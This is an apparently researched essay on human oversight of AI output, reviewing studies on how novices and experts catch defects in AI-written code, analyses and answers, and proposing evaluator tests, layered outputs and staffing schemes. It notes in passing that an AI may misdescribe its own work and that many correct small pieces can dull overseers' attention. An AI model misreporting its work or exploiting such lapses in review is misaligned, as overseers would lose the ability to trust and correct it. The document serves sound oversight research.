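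People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a defect. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, people rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least for comparing one person's work on different tasks. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

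Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how each of the 71 attempts with a hidden defect ended:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
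| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, people never tested any specific risk. For the billing function, the right test was a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might reveal nothing. The published results don't break these misses down by skill, so they don't show whether beginners chose worse tests or misread what the tests showed.

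The order of the tasks may have mattered too. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Only six people had the second order, so the evidence is weak. But if the effect is real, splitting an AI's output into many small pieces, most of them correct, could make overseers less alert by the time they reach a faulty one.

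Even a single line can be hard to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are short statements of what must be true of a function's result. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion was for a function that looks for two numbers close together in a list. It compared only numbers with different values, so it ignored two identical numbers, the closest pair possible. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made programmers more confident than they were without any.

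### A flawed analysis that looked finished

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied an error much like the one in the hospital script. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants worked with an AI agent in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. By default, the agent would invent that record from the other measurements and then use the same measurements to predict it. The model would appear about 90% accurate or better, but that score would not measure how well it predicted real departures.

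This is a cross-piece error, because inventing the record and training the model can each look reasonable alone. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%) had the flaw in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed it. The difference between the groups is too small to mean much, since one more expert with the flaw would have reversed it (5 of 6 is 83%). When Ma and colleagues questioned participants afterwards, only two, both data scientists in the expert group, showed that they understood the problem.

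Experts could explain their own work better than novices could. They averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed everything to several AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Half of the experts explored the data and divided the problem into steps themselves, while only one of the 12 novices did. The table shows how people began and what they produced. The validity score includes how they handled the missing record and whether they avoided circular reasoning.

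| How people began | People | Experts among them | Required work completed | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the data and divided the problem | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
| Asked the AI questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Pasted in the whole task | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |

Dividing the problem plausibly slows people down, but the higher validity score may have other causes. Four of the five people who divided the problem were experts, who might have scored higher anyway. The scoring also left out steps that people never reached, so someone who hadn't trained a model couldn't lose points for a circular one.

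Many experts in this study took smaller steps than novices, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply chose the largest piece they could handle. One expert said that at work they usually read only the AI's summaries, but that they would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. In more ordinary use, experts seem to hand over larger jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent and found that one instruction from an expert typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Both results would make sense if experts take smaller steps in unfamiliar work, as template theory predicts. However, neither study measured how much people reviewed at a time, and experts' instructions may simply have been detailed enough for the agent to work longer without help.

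Ma and colleagues also had the participants work for 30 minutes without AI. They edited a flawed plan and then criticised a flawed notebook, both about which employees were using an AI assistant. People often noticed faults that were visible in the text. For example, the analysis was supposed to measure adoption but left out employees who never used the assistant, and 14 of the 20 participants objected to this.

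Three faults were much harder to find because they showed only when someone compared a claim with the evidence for it. Three of the 20 participants noticed that a chart's scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody pointed out that the correlations were almost zero (about −0.005) and that the text never said so, or that the text described a cleaning step missing from the code. The results don't separate novices from experts, but all eight experts must have missed both of these faults, since nobody found them. Everyone had the whole notebook, so a large subtask can include everything an expert needs to find an error, and the expert may still not make the comparison that reveals it.

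Five of the planted faults were in both the plan and the notebook. Participants raised them 39 times out of 100 chances in the plan and 28 times in the notebook, where they also had code and results to read. The extra material may have made the faults harder to notice, but participants saw the plan first, and some may not have repeated faults they had already raised.

### Experts who redo the work and novices who defer to the AI

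Experts may also find it hard to treat oversight as different from the job they know. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups of participants found this inefficient, and one participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

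On reflection, the groups preferred to check a selection of answers, such as those given zero or full marks. When they designed their own interfaces, all four groups wanted to sort or group the answers, and two deliberately left out any button for accepting or rejecting a single answer. Grouping gives the overseer a larger subtask and could reveal, for instance, that the AI had given two similar answers different marks, which nobody would see by checking each answer alone.

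Faas and colleagues did not measure how many grading errors people found, and their study had no novices for comparison. Marking every answer again might well catch more errors than checking a selection. It might also keep experts from being swayed by the AI, if they choose a mark before seeing the AI's.

People without domain knowledge can't easily check an AI's work by redoing it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers without relevant expertise to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Those who had only GPT-4's answer and their own research were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

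Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many counted it as support when they found no evidence against the answer. That is reasonable for someone who would recognise such evidence, but a person who knows no surgery could easily miss it.

Half of the freelancers also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The questions broke the judgement into smaller parts, but this group did no better (73%). For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better questions might have helped, since the experiment tested only one way of splitting the work, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. But even with a more accurate model, people who deferred to it would get more answers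 right without being able to catch its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching trial, in which people working with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. That would raise their scores even if they couldn't tell when the assistant was wrong, so the trial is weaker evidence for oversight by non-experts than it first appeared.

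In the radiology study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that sometimes flagged one where there was none. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers rated the same share of the falsely flagged scans as normal (19 of 30). When they saw the false flags, the inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 as normal, while the very experienced readers still rated 19 as normal.

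Experience doesn't always fully protect overseers from an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, both groups were right about 80% of the time. Experts can also trust an AI too little. According to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

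### Where the expert advantage comes from

Experts might do better because they have larger chunks, more domain knowledge, or better ways of checking. Only the first explanation is a direct reason to assign them larger subtasks.

If chunks explain experts' advantage, it should grow with the size of the piece and nearly disappear when a piece is small enough for anyone to take in. No study has measured the advantage at several sizes. In the hidden-defect study, the advanced programmers did better even on single functions, which suggests that chunks are not the whole explanation. But a beginner may struggle to keep track of even one function, so the result doesn't rule chunks out.

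The argument that domain knowledge matters is stronger for the notebook, because anyone who doesn't know why circular predictions are worthless could look at both steps and approve them. But four experts also missed the flaw, so knowledge wasn't enough. In the hidden-defect study, the instructions stated every requirement, and most people know that a refund reduces a bill, so beginners more likely lacked skill with Python or the habit of asking what could go wrong.

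Anthropic's analysis separates knowledge of the subject from a background in programming. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a programmer. But an AI model rated people's expertise from the transcripts, partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. Someone who checked well was more likely to be rated an expert, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of checking. A session could also count as a verified success because its code passed tests, and in the Python study, code with hidden defects passed its tests.

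The best evidence that checking strategy matters is the improvement between the two halves of the hidden-defect study. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, a slightly larger difference than the one between beginners and intermediate programmers. People don't learn much Python or acquire many new chunks in so short a time. About the same share of people did extra checks in both halves, but they were much more likely to recognise the defect in the second. Familiarity with the tasks may also have helped.

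That shows people can improve by checking differently, but not that experts do better for the same reason. Survey results differ on whether experts check differently at all. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who write software by instructing an AI. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do had no programming training. Less experienced people more often asked the AI to try again instead of debugging the code themselves. In contrast, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that scientists' checking methods varied little with programming experience, although less experienced scientists trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

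The survey answers may explain part of the disagreement, because "I ran the code" could mean either rerunning the supplied example or testing a refund. Some experienced developers take shortcuts too. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they described treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

Knowledge and strategy are also hard to separate, because people need to know what could go wrong before they can test for it. The most likely explanation is that experts' knowledge helps them choose what to check and recognise a bad result. Chunk size probably matters less in pieces this short, though it could matter much more in a 200-line script.

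An experiment with tasks like the billing function could test this. Researchers would give beginners and advanced programmers short and long pieces of code, and tell half of each group which risk to test. If the hint closed the gap between beginners and advanced programmers, beginners' main problem would be choosing what to check. If beginners ran the right test but misread the result, they would lack knowledge. If a gap remained despite the hint, but only on the long pieces, that would be the best evidence so far that experts can oversee larger pieces because they have larger chunks.

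## Recruiting evaluators and matching them to pieces

An organisation hiring evaluators can't easily observe how they read or what they will notice, so it tends to rely on degrees, job titles and years of experience. These show a person's general background in a profession, but some of an expert's advantage comes from a much narrower speciality.

### How narrow expertise is

Chess players specialise in openings, the first moves of the game, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet had expert players recall positions and solve problems from inside and outside their speciality. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) adds that the players each specialised in one of two openings and ranged from candidate masters to grandmasters, and that they also saw neutral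 positions that were hard to link to any opening. All but one player did best in their own opening.

Players working within their speciality performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation higher. If skill follows a normal distribution, that is the gap between an average member of a group and someone better than 84% of it. Equivalently, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that a grandmaster outside their speciality plays only at the level of a master.

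The design makes this good evidence. Every player worked on both kinds of position, so differences in general ability or working memory can't explain the result. A difference in difficulty between the openings can't explain it either, because each opening was the speciality of some players and unfamiliar to the others. Solving a chess problem is closer to judging work than recalling a position is, although the players didn't have to find anyone's mistake.

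If statistics is similar, a job title isn't enough to decide who should review the hospital script. Two statisticians may have the same degree, but one may have spent ten years designing surveys and the other ten years building prediction models. The prediction specialist could be the better reviewer even if the survey specialist is the stronger statistician overall. The right piece size for the same person could also change with the type of analysis, in a way that a recruiter without statistical training wouldn't expect.

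The players also considered more possible moves outside their speciality, but didn't follow each one as far ahead. Gobet and colleagues cite studies in medicine, political science and experimental design in which experts fell back on general methods when they lacked specific knowledge, and so lost part of their advantage. A broader search might sometimes help a reviewer, since a familiar answer can stop experts from looking for others. An organisation could test this by pairing a specialist with someone from a neighbouring field, but the chess results suggest the specialist should come first.

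### What AI developers look for

AI developers now hire many evaluators and trainers from particular professions. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of professionals work part-time for developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through the recruiting company Mercor. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

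In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told staff that it no longer needed most of its generalist "AI tutors", who helped train its chatbot, and announced that it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes both statements. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had paused this hiring by June 2026, so the expansion may not have gone as planned.

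OpenAI has described its selection in more detail. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. For later rounds, OpenAI's *Contribute to real-world knowledge work* invites people with at least five years in a knowledge-work job to apply with a LinkedIn profile or a website.

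Other experts from the same occupation then graded the results. They ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work after seeing the request and its reference files. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took a grader more than an hour. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Some disagreement was probably due to taste, since graders also considered style and formatting, but the disagreement is another reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the correct answer.

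The graders therefore judged whole outputs, which at least gave them a chance to catch any error that spanned several pieces. But Patwardhan and colleagues measured which work the experts preferred, not how many errors they found, so the results don't show whether an hour was enough to check that much material. Grading each model also took 1,980 comparisons (nine for each of 220 tasks), or roughly 2,000 expert hours if graders compared one model at a time.

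A career record is quick to check and probably does indicate domain knowledge. It is weaker evidence of a person's speciality, and almost no evidence of how well they find errors in other people's work. In the breast mass study, for example, radiologists who missed the mass had about as much experience as those who saw it. Companies seem to have published little about how they decide how much of an output to give each expert. A quiz like OpenAI's could help them decide if it included faulty work to review.

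### Asking specialists to rule answers out

Judging some AI outputs may take more kinds of knowledge than any one evaluator has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose dividing the judgement by field instead of cutting the output into shorter parts. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues call this a complementary label, which identifies a wrong option without identifying the right one.

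Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisation picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out that option (a complementary label), and the organisation then checks whether the AI chose it.

Let q be the share of questions with a complementary label on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. This share is higher than the AI's accuracy A, because an AI can avoid one wrong option by choosing another. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives

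q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If each question has four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2). The organisation can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any question.

However, a complementary label carries less information than a correct answer. To estimate accuracy as precisely as n correct answers would, an organisation needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that gets 70% of four-option questions right, this is about 390 complementary labels for every 100 correct answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 7,100. Adding specialities therefore narrows each specialist's question but can greatly increase the number of questions.

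Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on existing questions. In two of the tests, the options roughly matched professional fields. In one, a model had to identify a company's industry from a Japanese financial report, and in the other, it had to identify the category of disease in a medical abstract. The table gives the model's estimated accuracy, with the average standard deviation of an estimate in brackets.

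| Test | Correct answers only | Complementary labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's industry, small set | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Company's industry, larger set | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Category of disease | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

Complementary labels alone were nearly useless for the small set of financial reports, which covered 16 industries. They worked well for the medical abstracts. In all three tests, combining them with some correct answers gave the most precise estimate. Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. On three tests, the resulting systems beat handmade designs. For these results they reported whichever of two scoring methods did better, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it was.

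No specialists took part. The researchers generated the labels from the known answers, so every label was correct. Real specialists will sometimes be wrong or unsure, and their fields may overlap. The formula magnifies such mistakes, because an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by K − 1 points, which is 3 points with four options and 15 with 16. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing methods for noisy or biased labels could help.

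The method also estimates how often an AI is right across many questions, so it can't tell an organisation whether to accept a single output. To extend it beyond multiple choice, Yin and colleagues suggest asking engineers whether a software fault comes from their own component. That works if the fault lies in one component, but with a cross-piece error like the one in the hospital script, every engineer could truthfully say that their own part works as designed. Someone would also have to be responsible for the connections between parts.

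### Measuring the piece size that suits an evaluator

The most reliable way to choose a piece size is probably to test evaluators on work whose errors the organisation already knows. Evaluators' opinions before they have tried the work are a poor guide, because experts can miss details in work they understand, and programmers guessed no better than chance which way of splitting a program would help.

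The organisation would start with AI outputs that several specialists have checked and found sound. It would then plant errors in some of them, ideally copying mistakes that AI systems have made in real work, and note which lines a reader has to compare to notice each error.

Next, the organisation would cut the outputs into pieces of, say, 25, 50, 100 and 200 lines. Each evaluator would work with every size but never see the same output twice. Different evaluators would get the sizes in different orders, so that practice or tiredness didn't favour one of them. For every output, the organisation would record three things:

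- **Errors found.** The evaluator has to explain what is wrong, since a vague suspicion can be right by luck. The total should include errors that the cuts made invisible, or small pieces will look better than they are.
- **False alarms.** These need counting per output as well as per piece, because they add up across the pieces of a script.
- **Time.** This should include the time that someone spends dividing the output and putting the verdicts together.

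Counting only the errors found would reward people for being suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the tendency to object. Its usual measure is

d′ = z(share of faulty outputs flagged) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an evaluator with small pieces flags 80% of faulty scripts and 40% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. With larger pieces, they flag 70% of faulty scripts and 10% of sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. They miss slightly more with the larger pieces but are much better at telling the scripts apart. An organisation that cares far more about missed errors than false alarms might still prefer the small pieces.

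Most of the outputs in the test should be sound. Errors are usually rarer in real work than in a test, and people may become less alert after reading several correct outputs, as the hidden-defect study suggested. If every output contained an error, the evaluators would know to keep looking.

Such a test needs about 80 planted errors per piece size, or 320 for four sizes, to measure a detection rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a 70% rate from an 80% rate takes about 290 errors per size if each size uses different errors. Few organisations will run tests this large for every evaluator. They could instead combine results from people with similar knowledge and use the size that works best for the group as a starting point for newcomers.

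### A quick test to choose a starting size

To place someone in a group, an organisation needs a quick measure of what they know about the relevant type of work. Kalyuga describes a rapid verification test in which people see possible steps from various stages of a solution, one at a time, and quickly decide whether each is correct.

Kalyuga compared the rapid test results with detailed observations of the same students solving problems, based on video recordings and what they said as they worked. The correlation was .71 for problems about motion and .75 for problems about graphs, and the rapid tests took less than a third of the time. A correlation of .71 means that the rapid test accounts for about half of the variation in the longer measure (0.71² ≈ 0.50). That is probably good enough to choose a starting size but not to make a lasting decision about someone's work.

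Another version asks people for the first step they would take. Experts often skip to a late stage of the solution, while novices begin with a small step. Scores correlated with ordinary test scores at up to .92, but this version works best when the tester can specify the possible steps in advance. Checking steps is easier to do online, suits problems with several routes to an answer, and looks more like an evaluator's job.

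For the hospital script, a question might begin, "The analyst has used all the patients to choose the twenty best measurements." The evaluator would then have a few seconds to decide whether the analyst can correctly split the same patients into two groups and report accuracy on one of them as a fair test. Someone who rejects that step knows enough to recognise the script's fault. They might still overlook it in 200 lines of code, where the two conflicting steps are not side by side as they are in the quick test.

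After that, piece size could change with performance. Kalyuga describes a tutorial in which students moved to harder problems once they had correctly verified every step before the final answer and rated the difficulty below 5 on a nine-point scale. These students did better than those without such adjustments on several measures, including learning time and mental effort. An organisation could similarly plant a few errors in evaluators' ordinary work, then give larger pieces to evaluators who keep finding the errors and smaller pieces to those who start to miss them.

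Kalyuga's review is less clear about whether people should choose their own tasks. Letting students control their own lessons has more often harmed learning than helped it, and theory suggests that such control suits only people who already know the subject fairly well. However, in a 2006 study by Salden and colleagues, students who chose their own tasks did as well as students whose tasks a computer chose for them, and both groups did better than students whose tasks were not personalized. In a pilot study from the same year, letting students pick from a computer's shortlist produced somewhat higher test scores, with less mental effort, than leaving the choice to the computer. Evaluators might therefore choose between two or three piece sizes that their test results support.

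### Output that each reader can expand

If an AI wrote its work in layers, an organisation wouldn't have to choose one subtask size for every evaluator. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed this idea for mathematical proofs. In *How to Write a Proof*, he describes getting lost in "a maze of details" while writing ordinary proofs and losing track of what he had already proved. Programmers manage complexity by arranging it in a hierarchy, so Lamport did the same with his proofs.

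A structured proof has a few main steps at the top level that together establish the theorem. Each step has its own proof made up of smaller steps, which can have proofs too. Every step has a name so other steps can refer to it. A reader can accept a step that seems obvious or read the proof below it. Drawing on twenty years of using the method, Lamport (2011) argues in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* that it makes proving things that aren't true harder.

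Suppose a proof has four main steps, each with four substeps, and each of those has four more. A reader who opens everything has to check the 64 steps at the bottom and 21 inferences (1 + 4 + 16), each from four statements to the one above them, for a total of 85 checks. An expert who can confirm the 16 steps in the middle layer directly has to check only those and five inferences (1 + 4), for a total of 21. Each inference involves only five statements, so even a long proof can consist of pieces small enough for a person to consider at once.

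Research on how people learn from linked documents suggests that a clear hierarchy helps novices most and usually doesn't hurt experts. In a 2003 study that Kalyuga describes, readers who knew little social psychology learned more of the main ideas from a hierarchical map of the topics than from a network of topics or an alphabetical list. Readers who knew more did about equally well with all three. The material was correct, so the study doesn't show that a hierarchy helps people find errors.

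Layers could also hide errors. If the top layer described the hospital script only as "chooses measurements, then tests the model", an expert might think this too routine to check the layers below. If it added that the script uses all the patients to choose the measurements and then tests the model on some of the same patients, an expert could find the fault without reading any code. Each step in the top layer should therefore name the data and earlier steps it relies on. Someone also has to check that the upper layers match the lower ones, because the AI may describe its own work wrongly.

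Readers also have to decide which steps to open. A generalist may open routine steps because their code looks complicated and skip a faulty one because its description is simple. An organisation could have a specialist mark the steps that everyone must open, or it could open a few at random.

Few mathematicians have adopted Lamport's method. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that an audience of mathematicians listened more calmly than one had twenty years earlier but was still not ready to try it. Part of the work is writing out all the lower layers, which an AI could do quickly, so the method may suit AI output better than it has suited human mathematicians. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in layered and ordinary versions of an output and giving both to novices and experts.

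### A staffing example

An organisation also has to decide how to combine people. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a set of scripts. Twelve are visible inside a single small piece, and eight are cross-piece errors. It tries three arrangements, with invented results:

- Novices judge small pieces. This takes 20 hours in total.
- One expert reads everything, which takes 10 hours.
- Novices judge the pieces and the expert checks only how they connect. The novices again take 20 hours and the expert takes 4.

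The example bases its costs on advertised pay rates for AI training. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes an article about a recruiter that offered copywriters a starting rate of $45 an hour. This can serve as an estimate of the novices' pay. PYMNTS gives rates of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys.

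| Arrangement | Errors inside pieces (12) | Cross-piece errors (8) | Total found (20) | Cost with a $120 expert | Cost with a $400 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices on small pieces | 9 | 1 | 10 | $900 | $900 |
| Expert on the whole | 8 | 6 | 14 | $1,200 | $4,000 |
| Novices on pieces, expert on connections | 9 | 6 | 15 | $1,380 | $2,500 |

If the expert earns $120 an hour, the combined arrangement finds one more error than the expert alone and costs $180 more. Whether the extra $180 is worthwhile depends on how much damage an error could do. At $400 an hour, it finds more errors and costs $1,500 less. The two arrangements cost the same when the expert earns $150 an hour (10 × 150 = 900 + 4 × 150).

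If the novices raise 12 false alarms and the expert spends ten minutes on each, the combined arrangement takes two more hours of the expert's time and is cheaper only if the expert earns more than $225 an hour. It would still save money with the attorney ($3,300 against $4,000) but no longer with the physicist ($1,920 against $1,700).

The example also assumes the expert can check the connections in four hours without reading every piece. Without notes on the data each piece uses, the expert might have to read nearly everything, and the saving would disappear.

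A second expert is another option. If two experts read everything independently and each finds two-thirds of the errors inside pieces and three-quarters of the cross-piece errors, together they should find about 18 of the 20 (12 × 8/9 + 8 × 15/16 ≈ 18.2). This costs $2,400 at $120 an hour. The estimate of 18 is probably too optimistic, because experts with the same training are likely to miss some of the same errors. For instance, all eight experts in the notebook study missed the same two faults.

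A trial with 20 errors is far too small to choose between the expert and the combined arrangement. If the expert finds 14 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 48% to 85%. For 15 of 20, it is about 53% to 89%. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 75% would take about 1,250 errors for each arrangement, if the two were tested on different errors. With only 20 errors, even the difference between finding 10 and finding 15 could be chance.

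Before paying for a larger trial, an organisation could count how many of the errors people have already found in its AI's work were cross-piece errors. At the detection rates in the example, an expert reading the whole finds more errors than novices reading pieces whenever cross-piece errors make up more than about 12% of the total. The count will probably be too low if reviewers have mostly worked on small pieces, because they will have missed many of the cross-piece errors. It should therefore include errors that people found only after someone used the work.
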